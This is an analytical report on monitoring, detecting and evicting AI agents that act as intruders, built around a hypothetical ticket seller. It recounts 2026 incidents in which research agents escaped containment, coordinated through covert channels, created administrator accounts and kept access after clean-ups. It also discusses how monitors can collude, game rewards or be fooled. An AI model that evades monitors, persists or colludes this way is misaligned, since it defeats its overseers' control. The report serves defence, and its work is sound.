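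Both methods reward a monitor for doing well on tests. The July agents learned some of their cheating because training rewarded it, and a monitor could similarly learn to recognise staged attacks and neglect real ones. A monitor able to cause incidents might also earn credit by causing them and then reporting them. The ticket seller's monitor has few ways to do this because it cannot deploy software or edit settings.

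Using monitors from different developers is worthwhile if the second is about as good as the first. It protects against a flaw or backdoor specific to one supplier and makes it less likely that the monitor and the intruder are copies of the same model. The measurements of shared errors give little reason to expect much more benefit. If a weak model is chosen because it comes from a different developer, most of its disagreements with the first monitor may be its own mistakes.

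A better way to make checks independent is to have them use different information. A monitor that reads network traffic can catch things that a monitor reading the managing AI's own account of its actions cannot, even if both run on the same model. The argument for OpenAI's plan to use several independent controls is that a group of agents would have to get past all of them at once. This is true only to the extent that the controls are independent. For example, two monitors that read from the same log store both fail if somebody falsifies the log.

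Separate channels make explicit agreement harder. The ticket seller's monitors should not be able to write anything that the managing AI or the other monitor reads, and each should submit its verdict before it sees the other's. Otherwise a mistaken explanation can spread from one agent to the next. If the agents have to communicate, they can use a channel that keeps a permanent copy of their messages for the engineers.

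Closing every channel is hard, however. Besides their main message board, the July agents passed information through other parts of OpenAI's package service and through outside websites. Any place where two agents can both read and write, such as a ticket queue or an incident notebook, is a possible channel. Separation also doesn't prevent persuasion through telemetry, which the monitor has to read in some form.

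### False accusations and rival agents

A monitor that earns credit for every intruder it finds has a reason to find too many. Suppose a correct alarm earns a points, a false one costs c points, and silence earns nothing. A monitor that maximises its score should raise an alarm whenever it thinks the probability of an attack is above

c / (a + c)

If a correct alarm earns 10 points and a false one loses 1, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the chance that it is correct is above about 9 percent. If false alarms carry no penalty, the monitor should report everything. The company therefore has to choose the penalty as carefully as the reward, and engineers have to investigate enough alarms to know which were false.

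Rivalry between monitors makes this worse if the company keeps whichever one looks better, because each then benefits when the other looks compromised. Agents can also mistake poor coordination for malice. In July, an agent found that somebody had changed a shared file after it had asked for the file to be left alone, and concluded that the culprit was reckless or malicious. METR presents the episode as a case of poor coordination. An intruder could exploit such suspicions by making an honest monitor look guilty, so when one monitor accuses another, the company should bring in an engineer and never switch off the accused monitor automatically.

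Agents with opposing jobs can also disrupt the system they share. Suppose the managing AI tries to restart the timetable service to clear a fault, and the monitor blocks the restart as suspicious. The managing AI treats the failure as another fault and tries again on a different machine. This looks even more suspicious, so the monitor blocks it too. Both agents are working as designed, but customers have no timetable until an engineer intervenes.

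The ticket seller can limit this damage by letting any monitor raise an alarm but restricting what each can block. A monitor might suspend a minor credential for ten minutes, after which the suspension lapses unless an engineer renews it. The company can also cap how many times either agent may repeat an action that the other has reversed. An intruder could deliberately reach the cap, so reaching it should page an engineer and leave the disputed change on hold.

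## How detection scales with volume, speed and capability

Even monitors that never collude or obstruct each other have to find a few hostile events among millions of harmless ones. The odds of detection are quite favourable when an intruder acts often, and much less so when it does very little.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the ticket seller's 100 million daily records describe 10 million events, 10 of them hostile. The AI monitor catches 90 percent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Every day it would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real.

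Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If b is the base rate (the share of events that are hostile), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(hostile | alarm) = b·d / (b·d + (1−b)·f)

Here the base rate, b, is one in a million. People who judge a test by its accuracy alone tend to forget b, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to a small network with a million records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught only 70 percent of intrusion records would still have 58 percent true alarms.

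Whether engineers can trust an alarm therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Each day, the ticket seller's monitor would raise only one more true alarm if it caught all ten hostile events, but 9,900 fewer false alarms if its false-positive rate fell a hundredfold.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

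The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that an event is harmless. When the ticket seller's monitor passes an event as harmless, it is almost always right, but only because hostile events are so rare. A broken monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9999 percent of the time.

Hostile cases can be much rarer than in these examples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A simple scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (about 2 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search confirmed four incidents, or about one in 120 million transcripts, and found no others as serious.

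Anthropic already knew about all four. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had found only three because the scan left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. The larger search is good evidence that few similar incidents remain in those records, but it does not give a detection rate. Finding four known cases again is an easy test, and a Claude reviewer may share blind spots with the Claude models it reviews.

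### Grouping events and adding evidence

Grouping related events helps because an intruder usually does several things, while most false alarms are unrelated. Suppose software sorts the ticket seller's ten million events into 100,000 groups of 100, and all ten hostile events land in one group. The monitor then raises an alarm only if it flags enough events in the same group.

| Flagged events needed in a group | False alarms per day | Chance of an alarm if the monitor recognises 90% of hostile events | Chance of an alarm if it recognises 10% |
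|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,500 | nearly 100% | 65% |
| 2 | about 460 | nearly 100% | 26% |
| 3 | about 15 | nearly 100% | 7% |

Requiring three flagged events before raising an alarm almost eliminates false alarms. It barely reduces detection of an intruder whose actions look suspicious, but it works badly against one whose actions mostly look normal.

The false-alarm figures also assume that false alarms occur independently, but in practice they come in bursts, for example when an update changes how a hundred machines behave. The software may also fail to group the hostile events together. Hugging Face grouped the July intruder's actions into clusters so small on average that a rule requiring three flagged events could have missed many of them.

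Independent evidence can improve the odds much faster. Bayes' theorem has a simpler form for this purpose:

odds after an alarm = odds before × d/f

The odds that a random event is hostile are 1 to a million, and d/f is 0.9/0.001, or 900. One alarm therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 1,100. An alarm from a second check that is equally good and entirely independent multiplies the odds by 900 again, which raises the chance that the event is hostile to 45 percent. Each day, about 8 hostile events and 10 harmless ones would set off both checks.

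Suppose the company then looks for an approved change that explains each remaining event, and finds one for 90 percent of the harmless events and 10 percent of the hostile ones. That would leave about 7 true alarms and 1 false one, which six engineers could easily handle. But the company would miss almost three of the ten hostile events instead of one.

These gains shrink quickly if the checks make the same mistakes. If the second check also flags half of the first check's false alarms, 5,000 remain. The record of approved changes doesn't help if an intruder steering the managing AI can have its own changes recorded as routine repairs.

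A defender can also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, while ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. The risk is that an intruder can keep acting during the wait.

### Busy intruders and quiet ones

An intruder takes many steps, and the defender may need to notice only one. If the monitor notices each hostile step independently with probability p, its chance of noticing at least one of n steps is

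1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing each step, its chance of noticing at least one is about 95 percent over 300 steps, 63 percent over 100 and 10 percent over 10. On the same assumption of independence, a monitor that noticed one action in 10,000 would have had an 83 percent chance of noticing at least one of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

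An intruder that is only maintaining its access may take very few steps, and a dormant one takes none. Watching for activity is then close to useless, so defenders also have to inspect the system's state, including which accounts exist, which plugins and scheduled jobs are installed, and what the agents' instruction files contain. An unauthorised account stays on the control plane's list whether or not anyone uses it. If each weekly review has a 20 percent chance of spotting the account, the chance that at least one review spots it over 12 weeks is 93 percent.

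Inspection cannot reveal a copied key, and if an engineer mistakenly lists an unauthorized account as legitimate in the inventory, it will pass every later review.

The independence assumption fails for activity as well as for the wrong inventory entry. Suppose the monitor detects 2 percent of steps in half of all intrusions, but none in the other half because the intruder uses a machine whose collector is broken. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of catching an intruder that takes 300 steps is about 50 percent, instead of the 95 percent expected if detections were independent. More steps would hardly raise it, because repeating a step that the monitor cannot detect gives the defender no new chance to catch the intruder. Defenders should be wary of any claim that a weak monitor will eventually catch a busy intruder, unless they know that its misses are independent from step to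 step.

An alarm also helps only if someone investigates it. In the Dropzone survey, companies never investigated 55 percent of their alerts. If the ticket seller ignores the same share at random, the effective p falls from 1 percent to 0.45 percent, and the chance of catching the 300-step intruder falls from 95 percent to 74 percent. With 10,000 false alarms a day, the seller would have to ignore far more than 55 percent.

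### The speed of attack and response

The measured cases from 2026 suggest that deciding what to do takes longer than detecting the problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the first alert.

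Investigators dated 7,677 of the agents' actions at Hugging Face to a single Saturday, an average of more than five a minute. At that rate, a delay of two and a half hours allows about 800 more actions. When agents took over OpenAI's package service in June, they created their first administrator account 13 minutes after gaining the rights to do so. Even an alert after 15 minutes would have come too late to stop them from creating a way back in.

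Attacks were already speeding up before these cases. In 2025, the fastest 25% of attacks took data out of the victim's network four times as fast as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks that Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The ticket seller would save more time by letting the monitor act before a person has decided, for example by suspending a minor credential, than by making the monitor faster. In the chatbot case, halving the detection time would have saved only seven or eight minutes out of nearly three hours. How often the monitor can act first depends on its false-positive rate. Automatic suspension would be a small nuisance with one false alarm a day, but the company could hardly operate with 10,000.

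An intruder that acts faster also gives the defender more chances to notice it. At five actions a minute, it gives the defender about 300 chances an hour.

### How attack and defence scale with investment

Better AI models will help both sides find software flaws, and it is not obvious which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attacker and defender both increase their effort. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's enough to find D. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to know

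S = A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed, for A and D no larger than N. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, because the defender has had no days to fix it.

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, S rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so more effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole front.

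In the model, defenders don't benefit until late in the search for flaws, because an attacker may need only one zero-day. In this example, the attacker can expect to have at least one until both sides have found about 99 percent of the flaws.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The ticket seller's managing AI deploys new software constantly, so the company would have to find flaws faster than its suppliers and its own programmers create them. On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender benefits if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. That may well happen if both use similar AI models. Such models often make similar mistakes, though this doesn't establish that they also make similar discoveries.

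*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that this result depends on companies investing in defence. If better AI lets attackers find 50 flaws instead of 10 while a company still finds only 10, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 45. Large technology companies may reach the part of the curve that favours defence while a small hospital stays on the part that favours attack.

The same reasoning applies to persistence, although the model covers flaws and treats the contest as a single round. Of all the ways an intruder can keep access, accounts and plugins are the easiest to list completely. An inventory that covers half of them is much less than half as useful as a full one, because the intruder can use an unlisted account. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same point about a wall that covers half of a border. This is a good reason to finish one inventory before starting others.

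*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people who say cyberspace favours attack or defence may be referring to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do or how difficult they are, among other things. The paper suggests that an overall verdict would probably not be much use, since defenders should try to improve their position either way.

### What each side gains as AI improves

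Defenders know their own systems. The ticket seller knows that its timetable service never needs the customer table, while an intruder has to learn such things by trial and error, and each attempt may set off an alarm. The company also controls the system's design, so it can remove unneeded accounts, shorten the life of credentials and plant decoys.

Vetted defenders can sometimes use powerful models before the public can, or with fewer restrictions, but that head start may be short. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that by April 2026 a model that anyone can download had overtaken some leading closed models on a test of vulnerability analysis. When an attacker runs such a model privately, no provider is monitoring how it is used.

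An attacker may need to succeed only once, while the defender has to protect every machine. Attackers also do not have to keep a website running, wait for an engineer's approval or follow a provider's terms. Once an intruder is inside, the advantage partly shifts to the defender, because the intruder has to hide every step, while the defender needs to notice only one.

Recent evidence leaves little doubt that agents can carry out much of an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign from September 2025 in which a group used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. That network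 was small and weakly defended, but three months later agents broke into a real company's production systems.

Cost matters as well, because cheap attacks can fail often and still pay. The expected cost of one success is

cost per attempt / success rate

In a hypothetical case, an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, so each success costs $1,000 on average. If the cost per attempt falls to $10 and the success rate rises to 20 percent, each success costs $50. Mittelsteadt and colleagues present the fall in attackers' costs mostly as a prediction, citing early evidence that models are cheap to run and succeed often. They worry that attackers will direct sophisticated attacks at many targets at once, overwhelming teams that now investigate only a few cases carefully.

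Detection makes repeated attempts riskier. Suppose an agent has to get past five barriers and needs about 20 attempts at each, or 100 in all. If the defender has a 1 percent chance of detecting and expelling the agent on each attempt, the agent gets past all five barriers 37 percent of the time. If the chance is 3 percent, the agent succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling by Lohn that similarly found that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. Barriers are therefore useful even if an agent would eventually get past each of them, as long as someone is monitoring them.

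Defenders have also gained from better models. In 2025, AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws flooded programmes that pay for bug reports, but by 2026 that problem seemed to have gone. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now receive more reports of confirmed flaws than they did before AI. The change is encouraging for monitors too, because false alarms had made the earlier reports useless.

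It is less clear whether agents will become harder to recognise. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect defenders to be significantly worse at detecting agents than ordinary attacks. Many current tools look for code or behaviour that recurs from one attack to the next, and an agent can vary both. An older automated worm did the same thing on every machine, so one signature could stop it everywhere. But the expected gap in detection is a forecast, and the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked in 2026 left distinctive traces. Many agents also run on the same few models, so they may behave similarly.

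### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how monitorability might change, and warned that some of the most useful techniques could degrade. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected.

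This mostly affects how well the ticket seller can monitor its own managing AI, because the company never had access to the reasoning of an attacker's agent. If the managing AI's account of its work becomes less informative, the company will have to rely more on network records, the control plane and inspections of the system's state, which do not depend on what any agent writes.

METR also has doubts about current methods. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they were not confident that existing methods would reveal a higher risk. If so, the claim will become harder to support as models become more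 capable. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

Existing detection records probably make monitors look more effective than they are. Rein observes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. A detection rate measured on such agents may not hold for agents that are better at hiding it. He recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the tools that record and display them as critical infrastructure.

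Small changes in an agent's abilities can have a large combined effect. If a monitor's chance of noticing each step falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent, its chance of catching a 300-step intruder falls from 95 percent to 59 percent. If the agent also becomes skilled enough to need only 100 steps, the chance falls to 26 percent. Defenders can raise the chance of detection by adding checks, but they have to keep measuring it to know whether it has changed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, even though AI developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents.

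### Detection beyond one organisation

A single company sees only its own part of an attack. If an address makes one strange request to one company, it is hardly worth investigating, but if it makes the same request to twenty companies within an hour, it probably is. When companies pool their records, each independent report raises the odds that the address is malicious. Pooling also repeats mistakes the companies share, since a harmless search-engine crawler may visit all twenty and look suspicious to each of them.

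AI providers may also see only part of an attack. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers ran so much of it on Anthropic's models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a later campaign against the Mexican government that used models from two providers, each of which would have seen only part of the activity.

They argue that governments and companies should make detecting offensive agents a strategic priority. Their main reason is that other defences depend on it: nobody can expel an intruder or shut down its infrastructure without finding it first. Governments also have almost no data on how common such agents are, and so cannot tell how much to spend on them. The report makes 12 recommendations based on five mechanisms:

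- Agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry identifiers that others can verify cryptographically.
- AI companies and defenders would develop AI tools for sorting alerts.
- Researchers would build honeypots, decoy systems designed to attract attacking agents and record how they behave.
- Companies would report incidents involving agents in a standard format.
- An international exchange would combine signals from AI providers, cloud companies and others.

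Honeypots seem the best first investment, because they would produce some of the missing evidence even if the rest of the plan does not go ahead. Identifiers are harder to assess. An attacker will not register its agent, so identifiers would help mainly by making unidentified agents stand out, and only once most legitimate agents had them. They would do little against a hijacked agent, which already has a valid identifier.

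The case for the whole programme is stronger on need than on evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves state that almost nothing is known about how offensive agents behave, and their main quantitative support is a model. This is a good argument for funding research, but a weaker one for making companies adopt identifiers before anyone has shown that identifiers improve detection.

A second proposal is to look for traces outside the victim's network. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in security, investigation and AI, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. The table gives their ratings for four of these, along with the main difficulty each would present in the ticket seller's case.

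| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Difficulty with a covert intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of misbehaviour that users publish | High | High | An intruder may have no users to report it |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Absent if the agent uses a private model |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of the agent | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High | Cloud providers hold most of the records |
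| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | The managing AI works at the same pace |

Traffic to AI providers looks especially promising because an agent needs a model for every reasoning step, and a few cloud companies run most of the leading models. The ticket seller could monitor this traffic on its own network without waiting for anyone else. Its payment machines have no reason to contact an AI provider, so a simple rule could flag any that do, with few false alarms. The rule would miss an agent that runs elsewhere and only sends commands to the machine. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that agents leave fewer outside traces as they move from cloud services to private hardware.

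The experts gave inhuman pace a low rating because they are concerned that such timing is easy to imitate. Their rating is a useful corrective to SANS Internet Storm Center's advice to watch for unusually fast machine identities.

Bollinger and colleagues describe their framework as exploratory, and they had no confirmed incident to test it on when they published it in June 2026. The July intrusion offers a test. The agents had used several outside services, so at least some traces existed beyond the two companies' networks. Even so, Hugging Face and OpenAI did not connect their halves of the incident until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Public traces alone would probably not have let them make the connection sooner, because the most informative records were private. Bollinger and colleagues accept this limit and regard open sources as a complement to private records.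 They also want cloud providers and independent monitors to agree in advance on what data they will share.

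## Removing an intruder and proving it is gone

When a company detects an intruder, it has usually found only one foothold, such as an account or an infected machine. An intruder with a few hours' access can leave several more. Eviction means removing the intruder and every way it has to get back in.

If an intruder has left n ways back in and responders find each one with independent probability q, they find all of them with probability qⁿ. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If they had a 95 percent chance of finding each account, they would have found all 22 only 32 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent chance, they would have missed at least one account about 20 percent of the time. Experienced responders therefore prefer rebuilding a badly compromised system to trying to remove the intruder from it.

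### The steps of an eviction

Suppose the ticket seller's AI monitor reports an administrator account that nobody approved.

| Step | What the engineers do | What can go wrong if they skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the scope | Trace what the account did and list every machine, key and agent note it touched | They close one foothold and the intruder uses another |
| Cut communication | Block traffic to and from the affected machines | The intruder watches the clean-up and reacts to it |
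| Stop workloads | Suspend the managing AI and stop everything the account started | Running code undoes the repairs |
| Revoke and reissue credentials | Cancel old keys, including those that sign tokens | The intruder logs in again with a copied key |
| Rebuild | Reinstall the machines from a verified state | Hidden changes survive |
| Watch for return | Set alarms on the cancelled credentials and the known routes | The company learns that the eviction failed from the next incident |

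The order of steps matters most for credentials. If engineers issue new keys while an infected machine is still running, the intruder can read those too. They should cancel the old keys immediately but give replacements only to rebuilt machines.

Responders often try to find out quietly how far an intrusion has spread before they act, so that the intruder does not notice and secure access elsewhere. Waiting is harder to justify against an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. The ticket seller could isolate each machine as soon as it has copied the machine's memory and disk for evidence, while it continues tracing the intrusion.

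Official guidance has a similar structure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its incident-response guide in April 2025 to treat preparation and governance as parts of the response. In 2021 the US cyber security agency, CISA, issued guidance for federal agencies affected by the SolarWinds compromise, which divided the work into stages before, during and after eviction. Neither was written with AI agents in mind. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident-response playbooks for AI third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that they found existing playbooks inadequate.

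### The July clean-ups

OpenAI's responders did many things right on July 5 and 6. They took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the service's storage for investigation. They also removed the shared credential from new research workloads and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6.

Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An attempt at 00:06 on July 8 succeeded, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. The agents had found a different flaw, which neither OpenAI nor the vendor knew about.

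The response failed mainly in its scope and in watching for the intruder's return. Its leaders treated the incident as a break-in at one server because they did not know about the message board that some of their colleagues had already seen. OpenAI's list of events records agents coordinating through a second copy of the service from June 17, but its account of the July 5 clean-up mentions only one copy. The three failed attempts on July 6 were a warning that something was still trying to get out. The rebuild restored the same product, with its remaining flaws, to a network where the same model soon resumed the same tests. A verified copy of a system includes whatever weakness let the intruder in, so responders have to change something as well as restore the system.

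The July 20 clean-up went much further. Responders removed the 22 accounts, terminated six workloads that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They initially blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment's workloads, and later removed the package service from that environment. They reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the entire cluster, including its database and storage.

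OpenAI also worked to contain the model itself. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models, but on July 29 they found another version, with little traffic, and shut it down too. A developer can overlook a running copy of its own model even during a company-wide response, so the ticket seller should not assume that its first list of affected workloads is complete. Some evidence may also disappear before anyone makes a list. According to OpenAI's timeline, agent-created workloads and storage volumes were gone by 17:11 on July 19, which was 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. The timeline does not identify who deleted them.

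From the start, Hugging Face's response was closer to the full sequence. The company fixed the two flaws that had let the agents run code, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which workloads its clusters accept, hired outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

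There is some evidence that Hugging Face succeeded in removing its intruder. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside storage on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's timeline also shows no activity inside Hugging Face after July 13. However, Hugging Face had an easier job than OpenAI, because its intruder came from outside and it could cut the connection, while OpenAI kept launching new agents into the environment it was trying to clean.

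### What "proved clean" can mean

In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models and datasets on its site, and that its own container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because a company knows what its own packages should contain and can compare fingerprints. It has no approved version of a dataset that users can change at any time.

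A match proves little if the intruder may have controlled the machine that stores the reference fingerprints or the tool that compares them. Responders therefore need an independent root of trust, a starting point for verification that the intruder could not have altered. For the ticket seller, this might be a laptop that has never joined the company's network, a signing key in a hardware device kept in a safe, and a printed list of fingerprints.

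From there, the engineers can work outwards:

1. Open a new account with the cloud provider from the clean laptop, and rent fresh machines.
2. Check each container image against the printed list, and its provenance against the build records.
3. Start a new control plane with new signing keys, and admit only machines that pass attestation.
4. Copy the business data across, but no programs, accounts or scheduled jobs from the old cluster.
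5. Move customers to the new cluster, and keep the old one isolated for investigators.

The old control plane approves nothing in the new cluster, so an intruder that still controls it gains nothing there. Moving to the new cluster takes days, and the company pays for both clusters in the meantime. The company must also still trust the provider's hardware. NIST's 2018 firmware guidelines recommend machines that can detect damage to their own firmware and restore it from a protected copy, but a customer who rents machines depends on the provider for that.

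Offline backups help because an intruder cannot alter a copy that is disconnected from every network. But a backup also preserves any access the intruder had when it was made. A full backup of OpenAI's package service from the last days of June, for example, would have included the agents' administrator accounts. The ticket seller should restore customer and payment data from backups but recreate accounts from its approved inventory. The managing AI should start with empty memory and reviewed instruction files, because its old notes may include claims that the intruder is legitimate.

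The engineers then watch for the intruder's return. If they put the chance that the intruder is still there at 20 percent, and the monitor has a 30 percent chance of noticing a remaining intruder in any given week, they can use Bayes' theorem to update the 20 percent figure after each week without a detection. The last column assumes that the monitor could never notice a quarter of the intruders that might remain, such as one who holds a copied key but isn't using it.

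| Quiet weeks | Chance it is still there, if the monitor could notice any intruder | Chance it is still there, if it could never notice a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 6.1% |

In the last column, the figure never falls below 5.9 percent, however long the company waits. The company can reduce it further only by doing something other than waiting, such as replacing the keys that the silent intruder might hold.

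The best a company can do is probably to write down its reasons for believing the system is clean. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something similar for training runs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, used in aviation and nuclear power, and OpenAI describes it as a goal it has yet to reach. For an eviction, useful claims are ones that somebody can test. An engineer can test "No token from before July 20 still works" by presenting an old token and seeing whether the service rejects it, but has no such test for "The intruder is gone."

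### Who may stop the system, and how fast

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff received an ambiguous alert and let the run continue. Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI has since adopted, uncertainty is a reason to stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the rule applies to likely breaches of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams are all paged and decide whether to pause.

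A rule of this kind still depends on a working shutdown mechanism. When a research model reached an outside chatbot on September 20, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. That is five times the 30-minute limit, if the rule covered this alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic shutdown failed, so somebody had to stop the run by hand. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July were insufficient.

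In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping research jobs, which it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the mechanism. A monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The job must request computing for each piece of output, and at the next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate it.

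A 35-second halt is fast enough, since it allows only about three more actions at the pace the July agents kept on their busiest day. But those 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to halt the agents. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and responders then have up to 30 minutes to judge it. Agents working at the July pace could take about 320 actions in that hour, so a fast halt limits the damage but does not replace eviction.

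Halting a model also leaves in place anything it has already set up. The small control program that agents left at Hugging Face was ordinary software that could keep running without a model. A company can halt a model only if it controls the computing the model runs on. The ticket seller can cut off its own managing AI in seconds, but if a criminal's agent is running on somebody else's machines, the seller can only block its traffic and cancel the stolen credentials.

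OpenAI's plan after the July incident also includes deciding who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. The ticket seller should make it easier to suspend the managing AI than to restart it. Any on-call engineer could suspend it without asking anyone, while restarting it would take two people, one of whom had no part in the original decision. Governments may eventually want a role in these decisions too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reported in August that US lawmakers were increasing efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

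### False alarms and deliberate triggers

Automatic shutdown removes the wait for a decision, at the price of acting on false alarms. It is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the expected loss from leaving an intruder alone until a person can decide, and C the cost of the shutdown. Suppose L is $50,000 for an hour's wait. Suspending the managing AI for that hour costs $500 in delayed repairs, so it pays whenever p is above 1 percent. Stopping the payment service costs $20,000 in lost sales and needs p to be above 40 percent.

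With the ticket seller's monitor, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real, which is too few to justify suspending the managing AI or stopping payments. When two independent checks agree, the chance that the alarm is real rises to about 45 percent, which is ample for suspending the AI but barely enough for stopping payments. The formula also treats each alarm separately, so it leaves out the combined effect of repeated false alarms. Two such checks would still agree wrongly about ten times a day, and a shop that closed for an hour each time would lose most of its customers. It makes sense to automate the suspension of the AI and have a person decide whether to stop payments.

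Pausing a session is less disruptive than stopping it for good. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built after problems with a long-running model in internal use. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. This works when the user can judge the alarm competently, which an engineer who wants a repair finished at four in the morning may not be able to do.

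An intruder might also trigger a shutdown deliberately, either to disrupt the business or to remove a managing AI whose routine corrections keep undoing the intruder's changes. Frequent shutdowns could also lead tired engineers to disable the shutdown mechanism.

The best protection is to ensure that an intruder gains nothing useful from a shutdown. When the ticket seller suspends its managing AI, the website should keep running on the last approved version, the AI monitor should stay on, and the control plane should block all permission changes until an engineer lifts the freeze. Engineers should investigate the cause of every shutdown, including apparent false alarms.

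Control Room is stricter. If it fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for model output until it is restored. An intruder therefore can't free a model by attacking the off switch, though it could stop everyone's research. That would delay OpenAI's work, but on a payment service the same design would let any intruder that could crash the switch shut down the service.

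### Running without the managing AI

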